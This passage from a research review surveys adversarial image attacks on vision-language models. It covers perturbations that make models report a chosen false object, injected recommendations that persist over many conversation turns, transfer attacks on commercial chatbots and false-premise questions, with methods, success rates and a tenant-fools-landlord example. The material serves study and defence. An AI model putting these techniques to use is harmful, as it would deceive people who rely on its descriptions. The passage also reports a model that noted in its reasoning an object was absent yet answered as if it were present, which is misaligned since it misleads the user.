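The paper also contradicts itself on model size. Its results section suggests that the larger model is more vulnerable, but its conclusion credits larger models with "marginally superior robustness". The experiment can't support either claim.

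### A stricter test on Qwen3-VL

Zhang and colleagues scored separately whether the target appeared and whether the source disappeared. They used 469 pairs of COCO photographs covering 102 kinds of main subject, including both closely related and very different pairs. They then questioned Qwen3-VL about the results of their region-by-region token matching, starting a new conversation for each question.

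An attack passed their strict test only if the model did all of the following:

- named the target as the main object in the image
- answered yes when asked whether the target was present
- answered no when asked whether the source was present.

For a dog altered towards a cat, the model had to answer "cat", "yes" and "no". If it reported both animals, the attack failed.

The share of pairs that passed rose from 38.2% at a budget of 4/255 to 72% at 16/255. The output-space attack stayed at about 24% over the same range. It often made the model name the target but rarely made it deny the source.

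At 4/255, the model confirmed the target's presence in 80.6% of the pairs but named it as the main object in only 54.2%. Some of these confirmations would have occurred without the attack, because a source photograph may already contain the target object or something like it. For comparison, Zhang and colleagues ran an adapted version of PA-Attack, another published method. At the smallest budget it had almost no other effect, but the model still confirmed the target in 8.1% of the pairs, which gives a rough estimate of how many confirmations would have occurred anyway. Most of the 80.6% is therefore due to the alteration of the image.

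PA-Attack also shows that making a model deny the source isn't enough to make it name the target. At 16/255, the attack made the model deny the source in 31% of the pairs but name the target in fewer than 1%.

A single AI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored all the answers, and Zhang and colleagues didn't check its scores against human judgements. This matters less than it would for long descriptions, since two of the three answers are a plain yes or no and the third is the name of an object. The labels are another source of error, because Qwen3-VL itself supplied only one word for the main subject of each photograph, and photographs contain other things too. Suppose the source shows a person and the target shows a dog on a lead with its owner in view. Even if the model responded exactly as it would to the target image, it would answer yes when asked about a person. The strict test would count this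 as a failure and so underestimate the attack.

The results were similar on the older Qwen2.5-VL, with 33.0% passing at 4/255 and 66.1% at 8/255. On LLaVA-1.5, the search didn't converge within the allowed steps, so Zhang and colleagues report no success rate.

Video needed even smaller changes. At 1/255, which lets each colour value change by only one level, 35.9% of 128 pairs of five-second clips passed the strict test, and the model confirmed the target in 70.3%. The same limit produced almost no complete replacements in photographs. The clips came from a different collection with fewer kinds of subject, so video may not be inherently easier to attack. With so few pairs, the 35.9% has a margin of error of about eight percentage points.

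The number of frames doesn't seem to explain the difference. At 2/255, the strict success rate stayed between 55% and 63% whether the model sampled 4, 10 or 20 frames from each clip. The output-space attack became less effective with more frames, mainly because the model denied the source less often. Zhang and colleagues suggest that each extra frame adds evidence of the source, which the output-space attack has to override.

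### When source and target merge

At 4/255, Zhang and colleagues found what they call partial replacement in 42.4% of the photographs, meaning that the model confirmed the target but either still reported the source or failed to name the target as the main object. They report that semantic fusion was common, but give only examples and don't measure how often it happened.

In one example, the source clip was a scene from a film and the target clip showed someone peeling potatoes. Qwen3-VL described the woman from the film peeling a cylindrical object with a knife outdoors, and mentioned the film clip's watermark. When asked for the main object or activity, it answered "banana", which was in neither clip. In another example, a clip of a cat was altered towards a clip of sauce. The resulting description gave a detailed account of cooking in a kitchen with the patterned tiles and red-capped bottle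 from the cat clip.

Islam and colleagues had recorded similar answers before the phenomenon had a name. When they altered a picture of a tidy desk towards one of a skier, Janus-Pro reported a computer monitor displaying a skier in mid-air. It also answered that there were no office items beside the computer because the desk was covered in snow. When they paired an aeroplane on a runway with a steam engine, the model described a museum exhibit containing both.

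A partly altered image probably gives the language model visual tokens that carry evidence of two scenes. The model has learned from descriptions of single scenes, so the most probable text may be one that combines the two, describing a skier above a desk as a skier on a screen. Neither study tests this explanation. Fusion also occurred when Zhang and colleagues matched every region separately, so it does not seem to depend on the averaging that Islam and colleagues used.

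An attack that fails the strict test can therefore mislead. The invented kitchen contains real tiles and a real bottle, and someone who recognises them has a reason to trust the rest of the description. The text also shows no sign of conflict, such as hesitation or garbled wording, that might prompt a second look. Fusion sometimes gives the attack away by producing an odd scene, such as the cows on a plate in Janus-Pro's output, but other combinations, such as a skier on a computer screen, are ordinary.

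Whether partial replacement is enough depends on what the user asks. If the landlord who forbids dogs asks only whether the photograph shows a cat, the tenant just needs a yes, and the comparable figure is 80.6%. If the landlord asks whether there is a dog, the attack must also remove the source, which is harder. The model's answer about the cat doesn't show whether the dog has been removed.

### Controlling the words, and keeping control

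Some attackers want the model to produce an exact sentence rather than describe a false scene. In 2025, Wang and colleagues attacked four open models with 500 combinations of prompt, image and target sentence, and obtained the target sentence about 90% of the time. The target sentences were unrelated to the images. One was a warning that the model "could be maliciously manipulated".

They also tested hallucination directly, by trying to make each model deny an object that was plainly in view. At 4/255 this worked on at least 98.97% of 518 images, whereas the models wrongly denied at most 6.7% of the objects in the unaltered images. This task is much easier than the strict test on Qwen3-VL, because the attacker knows the question in advance, needs only a "no" and does not have to put anything in the object's place.

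Because users choose their own questions, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Hijacking*, measured how often an altered image still produces the chosen reply when the question changes. They altered each image to produce a fixed reply, such as "Sorry, I cannot assist with it", and counted only exact matches. At a budget of 16/255, the 2025 attack produced the reply on InternVL-2.5 94.4% of the time with the question used in the search, 3.5% with a rephrased question, and 0.1% with an unrelated one.

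The researchers traced the difference to attention, the mechanism that sets how strongly each earlier token influences the next word. Replies that persisted after the question changed depended mostly on the visual tokens, whereas in the other cases the words of the new question had regained their influence. So they added a term to the loss that rewards attention to the image over attention to the question. On InternVL-2.5, the new attack succeeded 97.1% of the time with rephrased questions and 95.7% with unrelated ones. On Qwen2.5-VL, the rates were 79.0% and 66.2%.

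In a separate test with one target reply, removing the attention term cut success on unrelated questions from 99.6% to 14.0%. This is better evidence that attention matters than the original observation, because only that part of the attack changed.

The hallucination test used the target "No, there is nothing in the image". After the new attack, 95.6% of answers to questions not used to find the image alteration were false, compared with 26.8% to 39.6% after older attacks. Since 22% of answers about unaltered images were false, the older attacks added only about 5 to 18 percentage points.

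In the attack by Zhang and colleagues, the model repeats one sentence whatever the user asks. This can make the model useless, but most users would soon notice. Token matching is better suited to deceiving someone about a picture because it lets the model answer each question differently while staying consistent with the false scene.

A third approach keeps the falsehood hidden until the user raises a certain topic. An image usually stays available to the model throughout a conversation, and Schlarmann and Hein (2026) exploited this in *Visual Memory Injection Attacks for Multi-Turn Conversations*, using a perturbation budget of 8/255. Their loss rewards an ordinary answer to the first question and a chosen recommendation when the topic later comes up. They varied the length of the conversation during the search to make the effect last.

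The researchers tested three open models, including Qwen3-VL, with recommendations for a phone, a car, a stock and a political party. They counted the attack as successful only if the recommendation appeared at the right moment and nothing related appeared earlier. It could still succeed after more than 25 unrelated turns, although they had developed it using conversations of at most eight turns. An older attack by the same researchers, optimised for a single reply to a single question, failed almost completely after the first turn.

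The recommended car, an "Apple iCar", does not exist, and the models' answers often included made-up reasons to buy the recommended products. This shows that an altered image can affect answers long after the user has stopped asking about it, although it is not targeted hallucination in the strict sense, because advice about cars isn't a false statement about the image. Qwen3-VL was generally harder to attack than Qwen2.5-VL, but the attack succeeded on some images for every model and every recommendation.

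### Attacking the encoder alone

An attacker may need only the vision encoder, not the language model. In *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models*, Zini, Addad and Kapusta (2026) altered images using only the encoder, which accounts for 1.6% to 18% of the parameters in the four open models they tested. On Qwen2.5-VL, this took about 100 seconds per image, while a search through the whole model hadn't succeeded after 20 minutes. Developers often build several models around the same encoder, so the attacker also needs to know less about the system.

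Zini and colleagues paired 1,000 photographs at random with unrelated targets and asked each model for a one-sentence description. Under their smallest limit on pixel changes, 0.05 of the full range, the description matched the target for 41% of the pairs on Granite-Vision, 26% on FastVLM, 9% on Qwen2.5-VL and 2% on Phi-3.5-Vision. Causing any wrong description was much easier, and the attack did so at least 93% of the time on every model.

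Even the smallest budget, about 13/255, was more than three times the 4/255 at which Zhang and colleagues passed their strict test on a third of the pairs with Qwen2.5-VL. The experiments used different pairs and different sizes of that model, so the rates aren't directly comparable. Still, the 9% probably reflects the method more than any resistance in Qwen2.5-VL. Zini and colleagues call Phi-3.5-Vision highly robust, but that result may also reflect the method. Earlier, in 2025, Wang and colleagues dictated the output of an earlier Phi-3 model in about 89% of trials, though with an attack fitted to a known question.

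### Vulnerability and practical reach

A successful white-box attack proves that a misleading version of the image exists within the budget, but when an attack fails, a better search might still have found one. The success rate is therefore a lower bound on the model's vulnerability for those images and that criterion.

Several results suggest that the true success rate is higher than the reported one. Zhang and colleagues obtained a strict success rate of 38.2% by matching all four of Qwen3-VL's sequences of visual tokens. When they matched only the three that the language model receives after its input layer, the rate rose to 50.1% at the same budget. On Qwen2.5-VL with a budget of 16/255, *Attention Hijacking* reports success rates on the original question of 21.6% and 26.8% for two standard search methods, 85.6% for the 2025 attack and 88.0% for the new one.

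An attack can reach a low training loss without making the model state the chosen falsehood, which matters for claims that some images resist attack. In *Corrupted but Correct*, Arokiaraj, Huang and colleagues (2026) tried to make Qwen2.5-VL describe 200 photographs as "A coconut." at a perturbation budget of 16/255. The word appeared in the model's own descriptions of only 38. For nine others, the training loss was low but the description didn't mention a coconut. This can happen because the search supplies the target's earlier words when scoring each later word. If the model starts its own description with a different word, a high probability for the rest of the target may not matter.

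Arokiaraj and colleagues argue that the language model determines whether the attack succeeds. They found that the altered visual tokens moved towards "coconut" in both susceptible and resistant images, but that the later layers reversed the effect in the resistant ones. If so, a model can receive a corrupted image and still describe it correctly. But the evidence comes from one model and one target, and the share of susceptible images (19%) is close to what standard searches achieved on the same model in *Attention Hijacking*. A better search might have succeeded on many of the resistant images.

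One of the paper's measurements also looks like an error. The paper reports that "coconut" ranked exactly 3,488th among the possible next words after "A" for all 200 images, before and after the alteration. The rank should vary across 200 different images. A word ranked 3,488th can have a probability of at most 1 in 3,488, which would keep the average loss over the three-part target above 2.7. The paper describes the loss as falling close to zero, so the two results can't both be true of the same calculation.

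Experiments with full access put a lower bound on a model's vulnerability, but they don't estimate how often attacks would succeed in practice. Zhang and colleagues gave the model each altered image without lossy compression and at the same resolution they used when searching for the alteration. For video, their program altered only the frames that the model would sample, so a different sampling rate would select unaltered ones. They didn't test whether the effect survives the resizing and compression that images commonly undergo online. *Attention Hijacking* reports that its attack's success rate on unrelated questions fell from 99.6% to 62.0% after ordinary JPEG compression and to 74.0% after cropping. These drops are substantial, but an attacker would still have a good chance of success.

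In another respect, average rates understate the danger. As Schlarmann and Hein point out, an attacker can test many altered images in advance and distribute only those that work. If each photograph of the tenant's dog had an independent 38.2% chance of passing the strict test, at least one of five would pass 91% of the time. Photographs of the same dog are unlikely to be fully independent, so the real figure would probably be lower, but still well above 38.2%.

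The attacker also needs the weights, which anyone can download for the models in these experiments. Companies often adapt such models for their own products, but adapting a model may not protect it. Schlarmann and Hein made images for Qwen3-VL and tried them on two models that other developers had fine-tuned from it, one for Southeast Asian languages and one for medicine. The images succeeded at rates similar to those on the original. Both the 2025 attack and *Attention Hijacking* transferred poorly between models with different origins.

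## Transfer experiments on commercial models

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their main models secret, so outsiders have to rely on transfer attacks, which use images altered on open encoders. In 2026, Jia and colleagues reported an average success rate of 75.0% for their transfer attack across six commercial models. That rate depends heavily on the threshold for success, which was a similarity score of at least 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1, between the model's descriptions of the altered photograph and the target picture.

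### Why the effect can carry over

An altered photograph is likely to mislead a hidden encoder only if it has acquired features that the hidden encoder also recognises, so a close match on the open encoders is not enough. *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compared several ways of matching the altered photograph to the target. Matching whole picture to whole picture brought the open encoders' outputs closest together but had the lowest success rate on other models. The paper also examined failures of earlier attacks, in which the pixel changes looked much like uniform noise. Commercial models often responded to these images with vague words such as "blurry" or "abstract". The share of vague answers ranged from 6% for one attack on GPT-4o to 76% for another on Gemini 2.0. The changes evidently affected the hidden models but were not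 specific enough to convey the target.

M-Attack compares a randomly chosen part of the altered photograph with the target at each step of the search. Over many steps, each part has to resemble the target by itself, so a pattern that works only across the whole image isn't enough.

Jia, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Feature Optimal Alignment*, added a more detailed comparison. Their method, FOA-Attack, sorts the features of each picture's regions into a few groups, then pairs the groups across the two pictures. The local part of the loss is

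L_local = Σ_a Σ_b π_ab ( 1 − cos( x_a, y_b ) )

Here x_a is the average of one group of features in the altered photograph, y_b is the average of one group in the target, and π_ab is how much of group a the program pairs with group b. The program looks for the pairing with the least total mismatch. It can match the dog's fur with the cat's fur wherever each appears in its picture.

FOA-Attack has to pair every group with something, even a patch of carpet in the source that has no counterpart in the target. The 2026 attack by Jia and colleagues relaxes this requirement for groups without a good match. On 100 pairs of pictures, removing the local comparison lowered its average success on six commercial models from 85.5% to 69.2%. Removing the variations in brightness and colour from the search lowered it to 67.5%. Jia and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions about the hidden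 model, pairing similar groups makes more progress in one step of the search than pairing everything with everything. They note that the proof doesn't establish whether any commercial model meets those assumptions.

Using several encoders matters even more. Yuan, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, normally used three versions of CLIP. When they used only one, their attack's average success rate on GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash fell from 57% to 14%, and M-Attack's fell from 33% to less than 2%. Gupta and colleagues had found no benefit from adding classifiers, but their classifiers all had the same architecture. The three versions of CLIP divide pictures into regions of different sizes, and one was trained on a different collection of images.

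Using more than three encoders may improve the success rate little. Jia and colleagues ran M-Attack with five encoders, two of which were not versions of CLIP, and it succeeded on 21.9% of pairs with GPT-5.4 and 42.5% with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Yuan and colleagues obtained 23.4% and 42.1% with three encoders. The comparison is rough because the two teams worded their requests to the models differently, but the close agreement suggests that the measurements are reproducible.

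These results don't show whether the attacks work because commercial models use close relatives of the open encoders. Jia and colleagues tested six open models, and the success rate was highest (91.0%) on a larger relative of one of the models used in the search. The average across all six was 86.3%, about 11 percentage points higher than on the commercial models.

### Successive attacks on the same models

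In 2023, Zhao and colleagues published an attack that matched whole pictures and worked on open models of the time, such as LLaVA. Li and colleagues reported that another attack from that year succeeded on 22% of images with Bard, then Google's chatbot. Both attacks are now obsolete. When Yuan and colleagues tried them on six commercial models with 100 pairs of pictures, the first succeeded at most once on each model, and the Bard attack never succeeded.

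M-Attack appeared in March 2025 and FOA-Attack in May 2025. The 2026 attacks refine the same approach. M-Attack-V2 targets finer details, and MPCAttack combines encoders trained in different ways. Yuan and colleagues' FRA-Attack focuses the local comparison on features that vary sharply between regions. It also smooths the calculated pixel changes to remove noise specific to the open encoders.

Jia and colleagues compared most of these methods on 1,000 pairs of pictures, with a perturbation budget of 16/255. The source photographs came from a 2017 competition on adversarial images, and the targets came from COCO. For each pair, the commercial model described the altered photograph and the target picture in at most 25 words each, and GPT-4o scored how similar the two descriptions were. The table gives the percentage of pairs that scored at least 0.5. The last five models are newer, and the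 team tested them in August 2026, without M-Attack.

| Model | M-Attack | M-Attack-V2 | MPCAttack | Jia and colleagues (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 21.9 | 38.3 | 39.0 | 67.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 28.5 | 45.4 | 45.3 | 69.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 42.5 | 63.0 | 62.1 | 74.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 53.5 | 72.3 | 72.4 | 82.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 31.2 | 50.6 | 67.5 | 78.9 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 30.9 | 52.5 | 67.3 | 77.6 |
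| **Average of these six** | 34.8 | 53.7 | 58.9 | 75.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | – | 24.5 | 25.0 | 55.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | – | 29.6 | 29.9 | 59.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | 32.3 | 31.5 | 61.4 |
| Claude Opus 5 | – | 66.9 | 68.3 | 75.6 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | – | 55.3 | 71.3 | 81.2 |
| **Average of these five** | – | 41.7 | 45.2 | 66.7 |

With 1,000 pairs, each rate has a margin of error of about three percentage points, so the differences between the newest attack and its predecessors are not due to chance. The results for the five newer models are better evidence because Jia and colleagues tuned some of their attack's settings on the first six.

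The fall in the average from 75.0% to 66.7% overstates how much more resistant the newer models are. Three of the five newer models come from OpenAI, whose models were already the hardest to mislead. If each company counts equally, the average falls only from 75.0% to 71.9%. All three attacks did worse on GPT-5.6 than on GPT-5.5, and somewhat worse on Claude Opus 5 than on Claude Opus 4.8. They did slightly better on Gemini 3.7 Flash than on Gemini 3.5 Flash.

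The choice of target seems to make little difference to whether an attack succeeds. Successful pairs averaged 0.475 on a CLIP-based scale of similarity between source and target, and failed pairs averaged 0.466. The attacker doesn't have to choose a falsehood close to the truth, such as a cat in place of a dog.

### What the judge accepts

Under the judge's instructions, only descriptions that are nearly identical in meaning should score 1.0. A score between 0.5 and 0.7 means the same subject with a different perspective or missing details, and one between 0.3 and 0.5 means "related but not highly similar". The judge should ignore fine details and allow extra information that doesn't contradict the other description.

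That last rule makes the test much easier to pass than the one Zhang and colleagues used on Qwen3-VL, which also required the model to deny that the source was present. If the target shows a cat on a sofa and the model reports a cat and a dog, the judge may well give a high score. A semantic fusion can also pass. So 75.0% is the share of descriptions that match the target's main subject reasonably well, and an unknown number may still mention the source.

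A success rate means little without the pass rate for images that should have failed. At a threshold of 0.5, chance matches contribute almost nothing. The weakest attack that Jia and colleagues tested passed on no more than 0.2% of pairs with any commercial model. Chance matters more at 0.3. The four oldest attacks in Yuan and colleagues' comparison hardly ever passed at 0.5, but at 0.3 they passed on up to 9% of pairs with commercial models. On the open model Gemma 3 27B, they passed on 54% to 68% of pairs at 0.3 and on 4% to 10% at 0.9. Perhaps that model often describes different pictures in similar terms.

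Yuan and colleagues also scored their own attack at four thresholds, using 1,000 pairs and a budget of 16/255. The table gives the percentages for three commercial models, with and without a reasoning mode, in which the model works through the problem before answering.

| Model | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 75.4 | 44.5 | 26.8 | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.4, reasoning | 72.9 | 46.1 | 28.9 | 3.3 |
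| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 76.8 | 58.5 | 12.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, reasoning | 92.7 | 74.0 | 59.9 | 15.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 84.4 | 50.8 | 32.5 | 4.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, reasoning | 79.7 | 51.0 | 34.8 | 4.6 |

On GPT-5.4, the same images and answers gave a success rate of 75.4% or 3.8%, depending on the success threshold. At a threshold of 0.9, the rate ranged from 3.3% to 15.0% across all the commercial models in the study.

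A score above 0.9 is stricter than most purposes require, however. Two accurate descriptions of the same picture can emphasise different things, and Yuan and colleagues don't report how often such a pair would pass. The attacker with the dog doesn't need the model to reproduce a particular description of a cat. Still, the low rates at 0.9 show that these attacks convey a subject much more reliably than a complete scene. Yuan and colleagues' keyword count suggests the same. They took up to three main nouns from each target's description and looked for them in the model's answers. At least one appeared in 73% of GPT-5.4's answers, but all of them in only 20%.

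The reasoning modes gave no clear protection. At a threshold of 0.5, the attack's success rate rose by 1.6 percentage points on GPT-5.4, fell by 2.8 on Claude Opus 4.6 and barely changed on Gemini 3 Flash. Repeating the attack with different random choices also produced differences of two or three points. This fits Kelly and colleagues' finding that more reasoning does little to correct visual errors.

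### A lower threshold and a test in the browser

*Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026) reports success rates of up to 97%, but it counts any score of at least 0.3 as a success. Its attack, VISTA, covers small areas of the photograph one at a time and queries a model about what remains. It then applies more of the permitted pixel change to the areas that strongly affect the answers.

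In one version, the commercial model answers these preliminary questions, 121 for each photograph. On 100 pairs, with a budget of 16/255, this version succeeded 97% of the time on GPT-5, 85% on Gemini 3.5 Flash and 70% on Claude Sonnet 4.6. When the open model Qwen3-VL answered the questions instead, the rates were 93%, 81% and 64%. Using the commercial model's answers raised the success rate by only four to six percentage points.

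Raising the threshold to 0.5 cut the higher set of rates to 69%, 59% and 31%, and raising it to 0.8 cut them to 28%, 29% and 7%. On Claude Sonnet 4.6, more than half of the reported successes had scores labeled "related but not highly similar" on the judge's scale.

Human judgement still gives the lower threshold some support. Three annotators, who couldn't see the scores, decided whether each of 300 answers matched the intended target. By majority vote they accepted 77.7%, while 79.3% passed the judge's 0.3 threshold. The annotators and the judge agreed on 93.7% of individual answers. A threshold of 0.5 may therefore reject some answers that a reader would recognise as describing the target. The annotators judged only whether the answers matched the target, so the check doesn't show that the source had disappeared from them.

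The comparison with older attacks is less convincing. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy found that M-Attack succeeded on only 9% of pairs with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and FOA-Attack on 20%, and they present VISTA's 64% to 70% as a large advance on a resistant model. But Yuan and colleagues, using the same threshold and budget, measured 77.0% for M-Attack and 82.2% for FOA-Attack on the same model. The gap is too large to be sampling error, even with 100 pairs. The teams used different sets of encoders and may have prepared or submitted the images differently. Until the cause is known, the results don't establish that Claude Sonnet 4.6 is especially resistant or that VISTA is better at overcoming its resistance.

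Most of VISTA's results came through developer APIs. In a separate test, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy manually uploaded 100 altered images to the web versions of GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. They report 92% success overall, but don't give a separate success criterion for this test or explain how they selected the images. The same version of the attack had averaged 79.3% through the APIs. A web page's image processing seems more likely to weaken an alteration than to strengthen it, so they probably selected images that had already worked.

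Even so, the browser test shows that an altered image can still mislead a chatbot after an ordinary upload. That is enough for an attacker who tries several images and uses the best one. In one example, a picture of a panda was altered to be read as a dog, and all three chatbots described a dog, so asking a second chatbot would not have exposed the error.

### Larger changes, small pictures and general requests

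The usual budget in these studies is 16/255. Zhang and colleagues, with full access to Qwen3-VL, passed their strict test on 38.2% of pairs at a quarter of that, 4/255. Transfer attacks need the larger budget. In tests on 100 pairs, Yuan and colleagues' attack averaged 4.0% success on three commercial models at 4/255, 28.3% at 8/255, 60.0% at 16/255 and 80.0% at 32/255. Even with its lower threshold, VISTA succeeded at 4/255 on only 26% of pairs with GPT-5, 11% with Gemini 3.5 Flash and 1% with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Keeping weights secret therefore offers considerable protection against very small changes.

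It is uncertain whether people would notice the larger changes. The figures for VISTA imply that a typical colour value changed by about 8 levels out of 255, compared with about 7 in three example images from Jia and colleagues. Those three images averaged 0.77 on a measure of structural similarity, where identical pictures score 1. Both papers call the changes subtle, but neither tested whether viewers could spot them. A faint texture would probably be easier to see in a clear sky than in grass or fur.

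All the experiments used source photographs of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for open encoders. A 12-megapixel phone photograph has about 240 times as many pixels. Before such a photograph reaches the encoder, a company's software may cut it into tiles or shrink it, which averages neighbouring pixels. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy found little loss when they enlarged their finished images to 512 or 768 pixels a side, but this is weak evidence about what happens when software shrinks a large photograph that has been altered. The tests also used mostly photographs of objects and scenes. Yuan and colleagues note that their method isn't designed for line drawings or screenshots full of text, so its results don't extend to the charts and documents that people often give these models.

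The requests were equally uniform. Jia and colleagues always asked for a description of no more than 25 words, which leaves little room to mention remnants of the source. Yuan and colleagues asked the model to describe the image. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy tried four wordings of a request for a general description, and success on each model varied by no more than three points.

The landlord who forbids dogs would be more likely to ask whether the photograph shows a dog. If commercial models behave like Qwen3-VL, which often confirmed the target without denying the source, that question would expose some of the alterations that pass the judge's test. Yuan and colleagues leave specific questions and longer conversations to future work.

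### Older attacks on newer models

Li and colleagues reported in 2025 that M-Attack succeeded more than 90% of the time on GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1. In 2026, Jia and colleagues measured a success rate of 28.5% on GPT-5.5. Part of the difference may come from the success threshold. Jia and colleagues use 0.5, as do Yuan and colleagues, but Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy use 0.3 and describe their metric as following earlier work.

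Yuan and colleagues found that M-Attack succeeded against GPT-5.4 on 55.4% of pairs at a threshold of 0.3 and on 23.4% at 0.5. If the original 90% was measured at 0.3, the stricter threshold accounts for roughly half of the fall from 90% to 23.4%, and the newer models and other changes in the experiment account for the rest. If it was measured at 0.5, the threshold explains none of the fall. Either way, M-Attack works much less well on GPT-5.4 than it reportedly did on the models of early 2025.

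Sample size may also have contributed. Li and colleagues' main test used 100 images. In Jia and colleagues' experiments, three different attacks each scored about ten points higher on a sample of 100 pairs than on the full 1,000, evidently because the pairs in the smaller sample were easier. Any single test on 100 pairs could be off by a similar amount.

It is hard to say when the fall happened. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy report 96% for M-Attack on GPT-5 at a threshold of 0.3, while Yuan and colleagues report 51.6% on GPT-5.2 at the same threshold. The gap may come from differences between the experiments rather than a sharp improvement between the two versions, because the two teams' results for Claude Sonnet 4.6 also conflict.

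Success rates have not declined steadily since then. At a threshold of 0.5, M-Attack's success rate was 24.0% on GPT-5.2, 23.4% on GPT-5.4 and 28.5% on GPT-5.5. On Google's models it was 42.9% on Gemini 2.5 Flash, 26.8% on Gemini 3 Flash and 30.9% on Gemini 3.5 Flash. The companies don't publish enough about their encoders to show whether the changes result from deliberate defences or from ordinary redesign.

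None of these studies tested GPT-6, Gemini 4 or Claude Fable. The newest models they cover are those Jia and colleagues tested in August 2026, and the trend up to then differed between companies. A low success rate for an existing attack would not prove much about a new model, because a different attack could succeed far more often. On GPT-5.6 Sol, M-Attack-V2 and MPCAttack each succeeded on about 32% of pairs, while the attack by Jia and colleagues succeeded on 61.4% with the same budget and open encoders.

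## Experiments that build on the model's own tendency to err

The attacks described so far make a model state a falsehood about a photograph it would otherwise have read correctly. Other experiments exploit mistakes the model already tends to make, by choosing the question, finding a photograph that happens to mislead the model, or altering a photograph to strengthen an existing weakness. Their results make it harder to distinguish targeted hallucination from ordinary hallucination.

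### Questions that assume the falsehood

Someone who wants a model to report a clock that isn't in an image can ask, "Where is the clock in the image?" Unlike "Is there a clock in the image?", which prompts the model to check, this question assumes there is one, so a correct answer has to reject that assumption.

*Towards a Systematic Evaluation of Hallucinations in Large-Vision Language Models* (Seth, Manocha and Agarwal, 2024) found that Qwen2-VL answered 87.3% of the direct questions correctly but only 69.1% of those that assumed the object was present. Within the second group, accuracy was 81.3% on questions about location, like the clock question, and 51.2% on hypothetical ones such as "What if we removed the car from the image?" Hypothetical questions are also harder to grade, because a model can correctly describe the street without a car and never mention that there was no car to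 remove.

On chest X-rays, four models scored about 50% on questions that assumed a disease, no better than guessing. They scored only 56% to 61% on direct questions, so their main problem was that they couldn't read X-rays.

*PVFH-Bench* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2026), a newer test, shows which false assumptions mislead models most. For each of 258 photographs, a model picked an object that was absent but looks like something in the picture, such as a magazine for a photograph of someone holding a newspaper. The table gives the average accuracy of ten models on four kinds of question, using that photograph as the example.

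| Kind of question | Example | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Direct, object present | Is the newspaper in the image? | 97.4% |
| Direct, lookalike absent | Is the magazine in the image? | 77.8% |
| Assumes an unrelated absent object | Is the television in the upper or lower half? | 72.8% |
| Assumes an absent lookalike | Is the magazine in the upper or lower half? | 43.5% |

The false assumption and the resemblance each lowered accuracy by 20 to 25 percentage points, and together they lowered it by 54. The models could usually tell the objects apart. In reasoning mode, more than two thirds of the errors on the last kind of question involved photographs where the same model, when asked directly, had correctly said the lookalike was absent.

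Politeness may explain some of these errors, but not all of them. A person who asks where the magazine is, when the picture shows a newspaper, has probably just used the wrong word, and "in the lower half" is a helpful reply. In one example, however, Qwen3.5-Plus wrote in its reasoning that the picture contained no license plate, considered which sign the user might have meant, and then answered that the license plate was to the right of the street sign.

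In the five models that *PVFH-Bench* tested both with and without reasoning, reasoning first lowered accuracy on assumed lookalikes from 60.9% to 40.2%. Kelly and colleagues had found that extra reasoning does little to reduce visual errors in general, but here it gave the models more opportunity to find something in the picture that fitted the question.

The ten models did not include GPT, Claude or Gemini, but a separate result suggests that the weakness is not confined to smaller developers. *Grounding the Ungroundable* (Ishraq, Nahid and colleagues, 2026) cites a system built on GPT-5.4 that answered only 39.2% of false-premise questions correctly. In the paper's own tests, Qwen3-VL-8B rejected 68 of 150 false premises while answering the questions, and caught 138 when told only to check what each question assumed. The model evidently had enough visual information but didn't use it while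 trying to answer. Running the check on every question has a drawback, because on another test it wrongly rejected 13% of the valid questions.

Training may encourage models to describe absent objects. *Describe, Don't Ask* (2026) points to a training set in which every question is about an object that is present, so a model never has to reject a question. It supports this explanation with examples of models that described an absent bicycle or dog after such training.

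An attacker can use a false premise to deceive someone else only if the attacker controls the question. Suppose the landlord who forbids dogs uses a form that copies the tenant's own declaration into the request. A tenant with a dog could then declare a cat, and the model would receive the question "What colour is the tenant's cat?" The tenant would have chosen the falsehood without altering the photograph.

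### Finding a photograph that already misleads

An attacker may be able to choose the picture even when they can't choose the question. *DASH* (Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein, 2025) describes a program that takes the name of an object and finds real, unaltered photographs in which a model wrongly reports that the object is present.

For "leopard", one version of the program generates an artificial picture. It adjusts the picture until the model answers yes to "Can you see a leopard in this image?" while an object detector, a separate program that locates named objects, finds no leopard. It then searches billions of web images for real pictures that resemble the artificial one, and keeps those that produce the same disagreement. Finally, it looks for more pictures like these to check whether the mistake is systematic.

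For 380 objects and three open models, Augustin and colleagues found about 950,000 misleading images, which fell into more than 19,000 groups of similar pictures. Some of the associations are easy to understand. One model reported a water cannon in pictures of fireboats and a cello in pictures of sheet music. Others are stranger, such as a leopard in photographs of beads and a dam in drawings of comic frogs. Augustin and colleagues suggest that a kind of patterned bead called a "leopard bead" may explain the leopard error. The images also misled seven other models, including the much larger Qwen2-VL-72B.

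These are ordinary hallucinations, since nobody altered the pictures. But someone who wants a model to report a leopard can pick a photograph from the right group and submit it. A definition of targeted hallucination that requires an altered picture would exclude this case, even though the attacker chose the falsehood and the user receives the same false answer. The method's main limit is that the attacker must accept whatever picture the search finds. The tenant, for example, needs a photograph of their own pet in their own home, which a web search won't supply.

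### Editing a photograph until it misleads

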